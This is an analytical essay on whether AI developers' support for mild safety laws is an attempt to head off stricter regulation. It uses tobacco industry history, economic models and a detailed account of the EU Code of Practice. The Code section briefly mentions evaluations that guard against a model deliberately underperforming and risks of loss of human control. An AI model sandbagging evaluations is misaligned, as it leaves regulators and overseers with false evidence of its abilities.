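# AI developers' endorsements of binding testing and transparency laws, and whether they count against the forestalling hypothesis

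## The forestalling hypothesis and how an endorsement could count against it

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For years they mostly chose their own rules for how to test models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made safety commitments to the White House that no law obliged them to keep. Since 2025 several developers have endorsed binding laws, such as California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported.

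One explanation of this behaviour, the forestalling hypothesis, is that developers accept voluntary measures, and then mild laws, to lower the chance of stricter laws. The idea is as old as the White House commitments. That month, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that the commitments might "forestall regulation", since Congress would feel less urgency if companies were complying voluntarily. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, gave an academic version, in which companies' evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques also work as means of legal influence. In October 2026 the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a federal bill Anthropic had drafted and circulated to lawmakers could forestall stronger regulation just when such regulation had become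 possible.

A company's support for a binding law counts against the simplest form of the forestalling hypothesis, which predicts that a company will praise voluntary safety work and fight any actual bill. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a well-known case that fits this prediction, in which large parts of the tech industry fought SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies. But the fuller form of the hypothesis also covers mild laws, so it predicts some endorsements.

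That creates the opposite danger, a hypothesis that no conduct could contradict. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sort the industry's influence into 27 mechanisms and define one of them, lobbying, as communication intended to influence decisions or create favourable positions. Letters for and against a strict bill both fit that definition. This is not a serious fault in their work, because they aimed to describe and classify, but anyone testing the forestalling hypothesis has to say beforehand which endorsements would count against it.

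Motive is also distinct from effect. A company can try to forestall a strict law and fail, and a mild law can leave a legislature with no interest in doing more on a subject, even if nobody planned it. Hacker and Pierson, in *Business Power and Social Policy*, a study of employers and the American welfare state, warned against inferring that a group had influence because it got what it wanted. If a state passes the weaker of two bills, as a developer had asked, the developer's influence may be the reason, or the stronger bill may never have had the votes.

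### What a law can require

Some binding duties demand much more of developers than others. The lightest is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Incident reporting requires the developer to tell an authority within a set time when something has gone seriously wrong. A law that contains only these duties is a transparency mandate. It does not prescribe any test result, so a developer whose framework sets a low standard can comply by meeting that standard.

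In a third-party audit, an outsider checks whether the developer follows its own framework and the law. The auditor looks at procedures, so if the framework permits a dangerous release, a company that followed it passes. Independent evaluation is a heavier duty because the outsider tests the model itself and may find something the developer missed or preferred not to look for. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate that would require big developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks from their models every four months.

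The heaviest grade is the power to block a release, and its strength depends on the conditions for using it. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

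This ranking is rough, because a bill can impose a duty that is heavy in name but requires very little. One of Hashim's complaints about the Anthropic draft, for example, was that its outside evaluators could certify themselves. A duty's weight also depends on which models it covers. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, reports one European researcher's account of companies trying to weaken the EU's AI Act by pushing to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. The change would have left the duties intact but applied them to fewer models.

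A new law's effect also depends on which other laws it displaces. Preemption is the legal rule by which a federal law displaces state laws. (Economists also write of firms "preempting" regulation when they mean heading it off politically, which is forestalling and needs no legal rule.) A federal floor lets states add stricter rules, so a modest federal disclosure law would leave Massachusetts free to require independent evaluation. If the same law were a ceiling, it would take that choice away from every state legislature, and only Congress could restore it. Birhane and colleagues list legal preemption among the tobacco industry's tactics.

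AI developers have taken positions on preemption as well as on the duties themselves. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company asked Congress in June 2026 to leave state AI laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic was offering to accept preemption in exchange for such a law, so how much its position protects state laws depends on what counts as rigorous.

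### Why a company might ask for a law

The economic model behind the hypothesis comes from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), whose *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* set out to explain voluntary restraint by polluting firms. In their model, consumers can get regulation only by entering politics, at a cost, and a firm can deter them by restraining itself first. The firm overinvests in restraint, making consumers better off, until a campaign is no longer worth its cost to them. This differs from an ordinary market, where an incumbent keeps a rival out by making entry unrewarding. In the data on toxic chemicals, firms released less as membership of conservation groups rose, which is consistent with the model. Maxwell and colleagues used that membership as a measure of the threat of regulation.

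Their firm acts voluntarily, but much the same reasoning applies to a firm that concedes a mild law. In an invented example, a strict law would cost a developer 100 units and has a 50% chance of passing, so the expected cost of doing nothing is 50. The developer can get a mild law passed by endorsing it, at a cost of 20. If the strict law comes later anyway, it replaces the mild one and the total cost is 100.

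| What the developer does | Chance of the strict law | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concedes nothing | 50% | 50 |
| Concedes, and the mild law satisfies most of the demand | 10% | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 |
| Concedes, and breaks even | 37.5% | 0.625 × 20 + 0.375 × 100 = 50 |
| Concedes, and the mild law opens the way to the strict one | 60% | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68 |

If the mild law eases pressure for a strict one, the developer is 22 better off for having endorsed it. If the mild law instead reveals alarming facts, or gives the state staff who understand the subject, a strict law may become more likely, which would leave the developer worse off on top of the 20 it paid.

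More generally, let the strict law cost S and the mild law m, and let the chance of the strict law be p without the concession and q with it. Conceding lowers the expected cost when m + q(S − m) is less than pS, or equivalently when q is below (pS − m)/(S − m). With the numbers above, that threshold is 30/80, or 37.5%.

If the developer already does nearly everything in the mild law, so that m is 2, the break-even chance rises to 49%, and almost any drop in the chance of a strict law makes the concession worthwhile. If m is 20 and the strict law has only a 20% chance to begin with, its expected cost is also 20, so the concession can't leave the developer better off, however much it lowers that chance. A developer therefore has reason to forestall only when a strict law is a real threat. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, found something similar in a later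 model with activists and boycotts. When a public regulator is present, the firm regulates itself to pre-empt public regulation, and the activists keep up the boycott to make such regulation more likely.

A weak agreement can exist where there was no such threat. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) studies schemes in which a government offers firms modest help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these schemes as a way to pre-empt traditional regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes environmental taxes infeasible, in which case the agreement did not displace a stronger policy.

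The best evidence on whether a concession reduces the demand for stricter rules is experimental. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials, and found that relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In a later summary, Malhotra (2019) reported simulations in which the side in favour of regulation dominated in 68% of cases without self-regulation. That fell to 4% when the whole industry made a deep commitment, such as 70% recycled content in plastic containers, and to 16% when it made a shallow one, such as 30% recycled content.

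A mild law looks a lot like that last arrangement, since it binds every company it covers and requires little of each. If the result carried over, mild laws would be an efficient way to forestall stricter ones. It may not, because the experiments measured what people said about voluntary programmes in a different industry, and a law leaves behind things that a voluntary programme doesn't, such as an enforcement office and a record of violations. In the example, nobody knows whether q is nearer to 10% or to 60%, but the company's motive depends on what it believes q to be.

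Either way, endorsing a mild law is compatible with forestalling. The developer in the example would like no law best (cost 0), then the mild law (20), then the strict one (100). Its endorsement can be truthful as a choice between the mild law and a gamble on the strict one, but it doesn't show whether the developer would want the mild law if the threat of the strict one went away. Political scientists have run into this problem before. Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, a study of business groups and Medicare, criticised scholars for taking the stated preferences of historical interest groups as their real views. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, objected to the assumption that firms which backed market-based climate rules preferred them to no new rules at all.

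### Other reasons to endorse

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. One policy analyst thought some companies could sincerely believe that public health and safety should come first. The head of a think tank accepted that some support was genuine but added that more self-interested actors could co-opt it. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they would avoid new compliance costs and competitors would be forced to meet the same standard.

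That last motive overlaps with the wish to burden competitors, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Only three of the interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. An economist said that building regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The interviews took place in early 2024, so they can't establish what the companies wanted when they made the endorsements since 2025.

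A company may also endorse a bill because it regards some law as inevitable and wants to influence the details. Wei and colleagues give the same motive as one reason companies fund government posts for people with technical backgrounds, along with the worry that badly designed regulation is bad for business. This motive is closely related to forestalling, but the company has given up on preventing the law and is bargaining over what goes into it.

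These motives can produce identical conduct. Innes and Sam (2008) listed two possible effects of voluntary pollution cuts: they may deter lobbying for tighter standards, or they may spur tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. A firm that makes such cuts may therefore be hoping for less regulation or for more. The motives should lead to different conduct when a stricter law is proposed. A sincere supporter should back the law if it is well designed, and a company that wants to burden competitors should back it as long as the competitors suffer more. A company that wants its own practice written into law has little reason to go beyond that practice. A forestaller should oppose the stricter law or keep quiet while it fails.

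Companies' statements about themselves do little to show which of these accounts is right. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft did not include everything the company would ultimately like to see in law. Both a sincere company and one that hoped no further law would follow the draft would say this. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that when a company circulates a bill, the bill is what it is asking for.

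### Five tests

Conduct is a better guide than statements, and the model suggests what to look for.

1. Does the law require more than the company already does? If it doesn't, the concession is nearly free, and the company would endorse it under almost any motive. A law can still matter in that case, because it stops the company from abandoning the practice later, but the endorsement is weak evidence.

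2. Was a stronger option available, and what did the company do about it? "Available" has to mean a bill or amendment with a real chance of passing, for the reason Lyon gave. The company's private conduct counts along with its public letters. Wei and colleagues noted that many industry players who support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and one of their interviewees said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company that praises a bill while its trade association fights it has not clearly backed the bill.

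3. Does the law cap stronger ones? A federal ceiling is the plain case. A law can also set a cap in a quieter way, by denying the regulator any power to tighten the rules as the technology changes. A state law cannot bind Congress or another state, though it can become the model that others copy, and whether that limits them or gives them a start is something to check in each case.

4. Was the endorsement costly? Part of the cost is compliance. The rest depends on how far the endorsement changes the odds. Suppose again that a strict law costs 100. A company whose support lifts the bill's chance from 50% to 60% has taken on an expected cost of 10. If the bill is hopeless and the support lifts its chance from 2% to 3%, the expected cost is 1, and a little good publicity more than covers it.

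5. Did the company later back something stronger? A forestaller has every reason to call the mild law sufficient, and a company that moves on to a stricter one is giving back what it had gained. There is a trap here, though. As the threat grows, so does the concession that a forestaller can afford. A law that costs 50 and cuts the chance of the strict law to 10% has an expected cost of 55. That is a bad bargain when the strict law has a 50% chance, and a good one when it has an 80% chance. So it isn't enough that a company's new position is stronger than its old one. The comparison has to be with the strictest option that was live at the time.

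### How far an endorsement should move belief

Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be forestalling as not. The more likely an endorsement is in one case than in the other, the more it should shift those odds. The likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

| What the company does | Likelihood if it is not forestalling | Likelihood if it is forestalling | Belief that it is not forestalling, starting from 50% |
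| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backs a mild law | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Does not back the mild law | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Backs the stricter of two live options | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Does not back the stricter option | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% |

The 57% comes from dividing 0.8 by the sum of 0.8 and 0.6. It is only slightly above 50% because a forestaller would quite likely have backed the mild law too. Backing the stricter of two laws under consideration raises the observer's estimate to 86%, since a forestaller would seldom do so. If a company endorses a mild law and then stays out of the debate over a stricter one, the endorsement is evidence against the forestalling hypothesis, but the later silence is stronger evidence for it.

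Endorsements of several mild laws are not independent evidence, because a company that uses mild laws to forestall strict ones would endorse them in one state after another. If they were independent, three such endorsements would take the observer from 50% to about 70%. Since they are not, the third adds little evidence beyond the first.

The larger update is also sensitive to its assumptions. If a forestaller would back the stricter option three times in ten, perhaps because it expects the bill to fail and wants the credit, the 86% falls to 67%. The figure is also only the probability that the company is not forestalling, and such a company may still back a strict law because its competitors would find it harder to meet.

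## Earlier industries that endorsed their own regulation

Philip Morris, then the largest tobacco company in the world, spent most of the 2000s asking Congress to let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes. Researchers know an unusual amount about its motives because a 1998 settlement between the tobacco industry and 46 states led to the release of internal company papers. *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) uses about 3,000 of these papers to examine why the company began to ask for FDA regulation after fighting it in court.

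### Philip Morris and the FDA

The FDA first claimed authority over cigarettes in August 1996, arguing that nicotine was a drug. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Shortly afterwards, Philip Morris announced that it now favoured regulation, provided it was "tough" but "reasonable".

Although the company had just won in court and could have kept quiet, it argued publicly and privately that acting now was better than risking more onerous rules, which is the forestalling motive in the company's own words. It thought that some regulation was inevitable and expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to write a milder law than a later Democratic one would. It had begun preparing before the court ruled. *Tobacco Company Efforts*, another study of the released papers, quotes a 1999 internal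 presentation that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on questions about less harmful products.

McDaniel and Malone concluded that Philip Morris's poor public image mattered more. In a March 2001 poll for the company, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of it fell from 50% to 35% once they knew that it supported FDA regulation. A better image could raise its share price, increase its political influence and make juries friendlier. The company later cited its support for regulation when it defended itself against a federal racketeering lawsuit. A company can gain these benefits even if no law passes.

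Philip Morris also tested its explanations for supporting regulation before giving them. Members of 12 focus groups found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, so the company talked mainly about stability and predictability. An AI developer that admits a commercial interest in regulation may therefore be no more candid than one that talks about safety.

Philip Morris publicly distanced itself from the two bills it preferred in 2001, sponsored by Representative Tom Davis and Senator Bill Frist. Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the *Washington Post* that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill and did not back it, but the company's public relations firm appears to have drafted talking points, an op-ed and a letter seeking co-sponsors for Davis to use. Other tobacco companies opposed both bills, which Philip Morris found useful. One of its lawyers told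 a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because their opposition would keep the effort from looking pro-tobacco. A split within an industry is therefore weak evidence that a company supporting regulation is sincere.

The company fought hardest to keep a clause in federal law that its published white paper did not mention. The clause, part of a 1965 law, barred states from requiring their own warning labels on cigarette packs, and courts had read it as also blocking some damages claims against the industry. When Frist's staff drafted a repeal of the clause, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told them that "we would do everything in our power to kill this bill". Frist's bill was otherwise close to what the company wanted.

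### The 2009 Tobacco Control Act

Philip Morris later endorsed stronger bills. In 2004 it backed one from Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine that the main health groups also supported. McDaniel and Malone thought the company probably knew that the bill would fail, but they had no internal papers from 2004 to confirm this. That suspicion cannot explain why Philip Morris supported a similar bill in 2009 that passed the House by 298 to 112 and the Senate by 79 to 17. President Obama signed it that June as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

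| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Required text and colour images on the top half of the front and back |
| Terms such as "light" | Keep them | Banned them unless the FDA approved the product as lower-risk |
| Changes to cigarettes | No change that made the taste unappealing or removed all nicotine | Let the FDA set product standards, but not ban cigarettes or cut nicotine to zero |
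| Lower-risk products | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Made the FDA weigh the effect on the whole population, including non-smokers |
| State powers | Keep the 1965 clause | Kept the bar on state warning labels, but let states restrict the time, place and manner of advertising |

Philip Morris lost on warnings, the word "light" and the standard for lower-risk products, but it kept most of the clause Scruggs had defended and a guarantee that the FDA could not ban its main product. PR Watch's *The Untold Story*, a critique of the company's campaign, had complained that the proposed regulations gave Philip Morris many and probably most of the measures it preferred. That description overstates what the company got in the law Congress passed.

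The Act let states go further than federal law on the sale and use of tobacco, but only the federal government could set standards for the product itself.

Philip Morris's 2009 endorsement does fairly well on most of the five tests. The law required things the company had resisted, and the company had moved to a stronger position than it held in 2001. But its competitors Reynolds American and Lorillard opposed the bill, partly because advertising limits would protect the lead of Philip Morris's main brand, Marlboro. A company can therefore pass the tests because a strict law suits it commercially.

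The Act had mixed results. Philip Morris dropped the name Marlboro Lights and sold the cigarettes as Marlboro Gold. The FDA issued a rule on picture warnings in 2011, but other tobacco companies sued and a federal appeals court struck it down the next year. Congress had left menthol cigarettes to the agency, which proposed a ban only in 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025. The Act made stricter rules possible by giving the FDA real powers, but the agency was slow to use them.

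### Mild state laws that blocked stricter local ones

While Philip Morris was seeking a federal law, the industry already had long experience of using mild laws in the states. Towns and cities had been restricting smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and tobacco companies had more influence over state legislatures than over hundreds of local councils. They lobbied for state laws that barred stricter local ones, and in many states legislators paired this bar with weak statewide restrictions full of exemptions. According to MMWR's *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999), a summary from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the industry's own documents described such laws as a priority. (Public health researchers call this preemption too, though here a state is displacing local law.)

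Merlo (1994), a memo by a Philip Morris executive, set out the plan for California, which was to sue San Francisco, create a "flurry of legislative activity" and file a ballot initiative. The aim was a statewide law that would accommodate smokers and stop cities from passing stricter ones. Voters rejected the initiative that November by more than two to one.

The tobacco industry did better elsewhere. Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, counted 18 states that preempted local smoking restrictions at the end of 2001. These states had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances each, against 81 in the others, but the numbers varied so much between states that the difference was not statistically significant. Workers in states with preemption were less likely to have a smoke-free workplace, though this result narrowly missed significance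 (p = 0.06). Smokers in those states were significantly less likely to support smoke-free rules.

Mowery and colleagues suggest that the bar on local smoking rules prevented local debates and kept people from living under such rules, both of which usually build support for restrictions. If so, a mild law that bars stricter ones also reduces later demand for them. However, the comparison cannot rule out reverse causation, because states where smokers already disliked restrictions may have been more willing to pass the bar.

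Evidence from within single states is more convincing. An Oregon law let existing local ordinances stand but blocked new ones. Stark and colleagues, whose study Mowery and colleagues describe, found higher levels of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in non-smoking bar and restaurant staff where the state had blocked local rules than where older ordinances survived. Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, followed states from 1999 to 2021 and compared periods before and after the repeal of state bans on local rules. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws while the state ban was in force and 27 did so after its repeal. In Louisiana the count rose from none to 21. In New Jersey it fell from three to one, though across all the states studied local activity was significantly lower while a ban was in force.

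The wording of a state's limit on local rules also mattered. Michigan barred local rules for restaurants and bars but not for other workplaces, and 20 localities there passed workplace laws.

Most of these caps lasted a long time. *Preemption in Tobacco Control* found that states had fully repealed ten of 25 smoke-free preemption laws, after an average of 11 years. Legislatures have kept adding caps to other tobacco laws. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* found that seven states had introduced or expanded them while updating the minimum age for buying tobacco, raising the number of states with such caps from 19 to 26.

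### How much a concession needs to offer

Malhotra and colleagues' experiments on voters, activists and officials come closer to isolating cause and effect, because the researchers controlled what people learned about an industry's concession. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists, and they surveyed the officials in a pilot for CivicPulse, a standing panel. Studying all three groups was a good choice, because a company that wins over voters still has to deal with the campaigners who draft demands and the officials who act on them.

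In the simulations that Malhotra later summarised, a shallow commitment by the whole industry weakened the side favouring regulation by 52 percentage points, compared with 64 for a deep one. This matters for judging mild laws, because an industry that wanted only to reduce the demand for regulation would have little reason to offer more than a shallow commitment.

These effects were strongest when every company took part. Philip Morris acted alone, its competitors openly opposed it, and the law it eventually got was stricter than the bills it had preferred. One case proves little, but this one fits the finding and suggests that an AI law most large developers endorse may reduce demand for further regulation more than one that divides them.

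### When business support led to stricter rules

Colorado's electricity market is a contrary case. In 2004 the state's voters required utilities to get some of their power from renewable sources, despite opposition from the largest utility, Xcel Energy. Xcel then found that it could comply easily, while competitors with old gas plants found it much harder. Xcel gained market share, and in 2007 joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

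Xcel had fought the first law, so that law was not a concession meant to ward off a second. It changed the company's interests, turning one of the state's most powerful opponents of regulation into a supporter. A mild law can make a strict one more likely in this way, even if nobody intends it.

A standard model of two competing firms shows when regulation raises a firm's profit. Suppose both sell the same product, the price is 100 minus the total quantity sold, and production costs nothing without regulation. A rule then adds c to one firm's cost per unit and d to its competitor's. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, the first firm earns (100 + d − 2c)²/9, as long as both stay in business. Without the rule it earns 100²/9, or about 1,111, so the rule raises its profit when d is more than twice c.

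If c is 10 and d is 30, the first firm's profit rises to about 1,344 and its competitor's falls to about 278. If d is only 15, the first firm's profit falls to about 1,003, even though its costs are still lower than its competitor's. The rule raises the first firm's profit only when the competitor's added cost is more than twice its own, so a small advantage in compliance costs isn't enough to explain support for a costly law.

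Businesses have also backed costly laws at the national level. Alcoa, BP and Duke Energy belonged to a coalition whose draft legislation became the basis for the carbon cap-and-trade bill that the US House passed in 2009 but the Senate never voted on. Firms were more likely to lobby for the bill when their competitors were in areas that depended on coal power. This is consistent with the model but does not prove that competition was the reason.

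*For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of US health and safety standards, shows how firms that want stricter standards on their own products can get them by choosing what scientific information to give the regulator. AI developers are well placed to do the same, because they know much more about their models than outsiders do.

### What carries over to AI

The harm from cigarettes was well known by 2001 without a disclosure law. McDaniel and Malone put the toll at about 440,000 deaths a year in the United States, and the argument was over how far to restrict the product. The catastrophic risks of AI models are much less certain. A law that makes developers publish their safety frameworks and report incidents can give a legislature information it needs to write a sensible stricter law, so a developer that supports such a law first has a better excuse than the tobacco industry had. Uncertainty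 also helps a developer that is trying to forestall stricter regulation, because voters have no agreed measure of the danger by which to judge a mild law.

Strict regulation also threatened Philip Morris more directly than it threatens most AI developers. No known change would have made cigarettes safe, and a rule that removed the nicotine would have destroyed much of the demand for them. An AI developer could undergo a demanding independent evaluation, fix what the evaluators found and go on selling its model. In the economic model, such a developer loses less from the strict law, which weakens its motive to forestall that law and makes sincere support more plausible. This reasoning applies less to a law that lets a government block a release.

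Philip Morris led a mature market and could predict fairly well which companies an advertising limit would hurt. AI developers overtake one another within months, so a company that endorses a rule to burden a competitor may later be burdened more than that competitor. Raising rivals' costs is therefore a riskier reason to support an AI law.

Because AI changes quickly, a ceiling on regulation is more dangerous there than it was for tobacco. Repealing a tobacco ceiling took 11 years on average, but cigarettes changed little in that time, and a city that regained its powers could pass much the same ordinance it had originally wanted. OpenAI was founded only in December 2015. A federal ceiling on AI rules that lasted 11 years could limit states to requirements that Congress had written for models several generations old.

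## The EU Code of Practice and its evaluation duties

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025 it has bound companies, including American ones, that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Article 53 requires them to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also mitigate the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

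The Code of Practice of July 2025 is one way to show compliance with both articles. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Under *Article 55*, a provider that does not adhere to the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code creates no legally binding obligations of its own.

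A company that signs the Code agrees to one way of complying with a law that already binds it. Philip Morris's support in 2009 may have helped a bill pass, but the AI Act would have applied to Google and Anthropic even if neither had signed.

Signatories, however, accept more outside testing than the Act clearly demands. The Act's explanation of the evaluation duty, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, lets providers use internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". A provider could read this as permission to do all the testing itself. The Code requires outside testing by default but allows exceptions.

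### From identifying risks to deciding on a release

The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its third chapter, Safety and Security, applies only to those with systemic risk. The chairs who drafted that chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have its duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

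*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process in which a company first writes a safety framework and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. The company then identifies the risks of each model. It must always examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, drawing on categories such as public health and fundamental rights, but it decides which of those the model poses.

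The company next evaluates the model for each risk. The tests must draw out the model's full abilities and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out those abilities as the people likely to misuse the model. According to the chapter, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. The chapter also requires methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the practices that providers already accept. The standard should therefore rise as the field improves, without amendments to the text.

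Finally, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must reduce them before going ahead, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. However, the company sets the threshold itself. It must justify its choice to the AI Office but does not need the office's permission to release the model.

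### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model. The independent evaluators may not depend on the company financially or let it control their conclusions. The company must give them adequate time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, an evaluator may learn only that the model refuses dangerous requests, not what it could do if someone removed the refusals.

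A company can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks, raise any materially different risk scenario, or have any known feature that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the Code appeared. This exception suits a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model, but a new flagship will seldom qualify because it can usually do more than the last one.

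The other exception is easier to abuse because the company runs the search for an evaluator and judges the candidates. It applies if the company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must then explain the failure to the AI Office and account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it can still release the model.

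After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, unless the similar-safety exception applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Few voluntary testing agreements protect critics this way. Even so, an evaluator who finds a serious danger cannot stop a release, and the company only has to report whether and how the finding influenced its decision.

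### Reports to the AI Office

The AI Office should have a detailed report on a model by the day it goes on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also include the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Requiring random samples is sensible because it makes it harder for a company to show only flattering examples.

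If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends a shorter one at once. The company must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

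| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

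### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others are smaller companies, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, whose models are far from the frontier, so signing the Safety and Security chapter places little burden on them. The list does not include Meta or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

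The large signatories gave different reasons. Anthropic said that it had long supported transparency, safety and accountability, and that the Code advanced them. OpenAI used its announcement to promote its expansion plans in Europe and argued that the continent should now concentrate on building AI. Google signed reluctantly. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI development in Europe. He also objected to departures from existing copyright law and to requirements that might expose trade secrets.

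Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the rules were harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions overreached. It must show by other means that it complies with the Act's copyright and transparency duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act. He had a reasonable legal argument on outside evaluation, since the Act does not plainly require it, but that does not show the requirement is unwise. Meta could also have signed just one chapter, as xAI did, if its main objections had been to the others.

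Both Google and xAI singled out copyright. A lawsuit over training data could cost a developer a great deal of money whether or not its models are dangerous, whereas external testing mostly takes staff time and causes some delay. If copyright was the expensive part of the Code, a company's acceptance of the safety chapter is weaker evidence of how much it would give up for safety.

### The drafts and the lobbying

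The drafters published three drafts before the final text. The third, European Commission (2025), had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The drafters merged several commitments, so the cuts were smaller than they look from these counts. Outside assessment had its own commitment in the third draft, but the final text covers it in an appendix and in the section on monitoring after release.

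The final Code is somewhat narrower than the third draft. The draft called for independent assessments of systemic risk, including model testing, while the final version calls for outsiders only to evaluate the model and leaves the company to judge the overall risk. The final version also drops a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report dangers, and instead lists non-retaliation as one of several examples of a healthy risk culture.

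Companies had lobbied hard before these changes. In February 2025, Kaplan called the draft's requirements unworkable and technically unfeasible, and Walker called the draft a step in the wrong direction. After the third draft in March, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objected to "burdensome external risk assessments". That objection is the clearest public evidence that the industry opposed the evaluation duty itself.

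Critics objected to the process as well as the result. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the Commission had invited model providers to special workshops with the drafters while civil society groups had much less access. When the final text came out, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, said that late lobbying had weakened it. Among other things, the group complained that the text had lost whistleblower protection and that the AI Office would receive key information only after a model was public.

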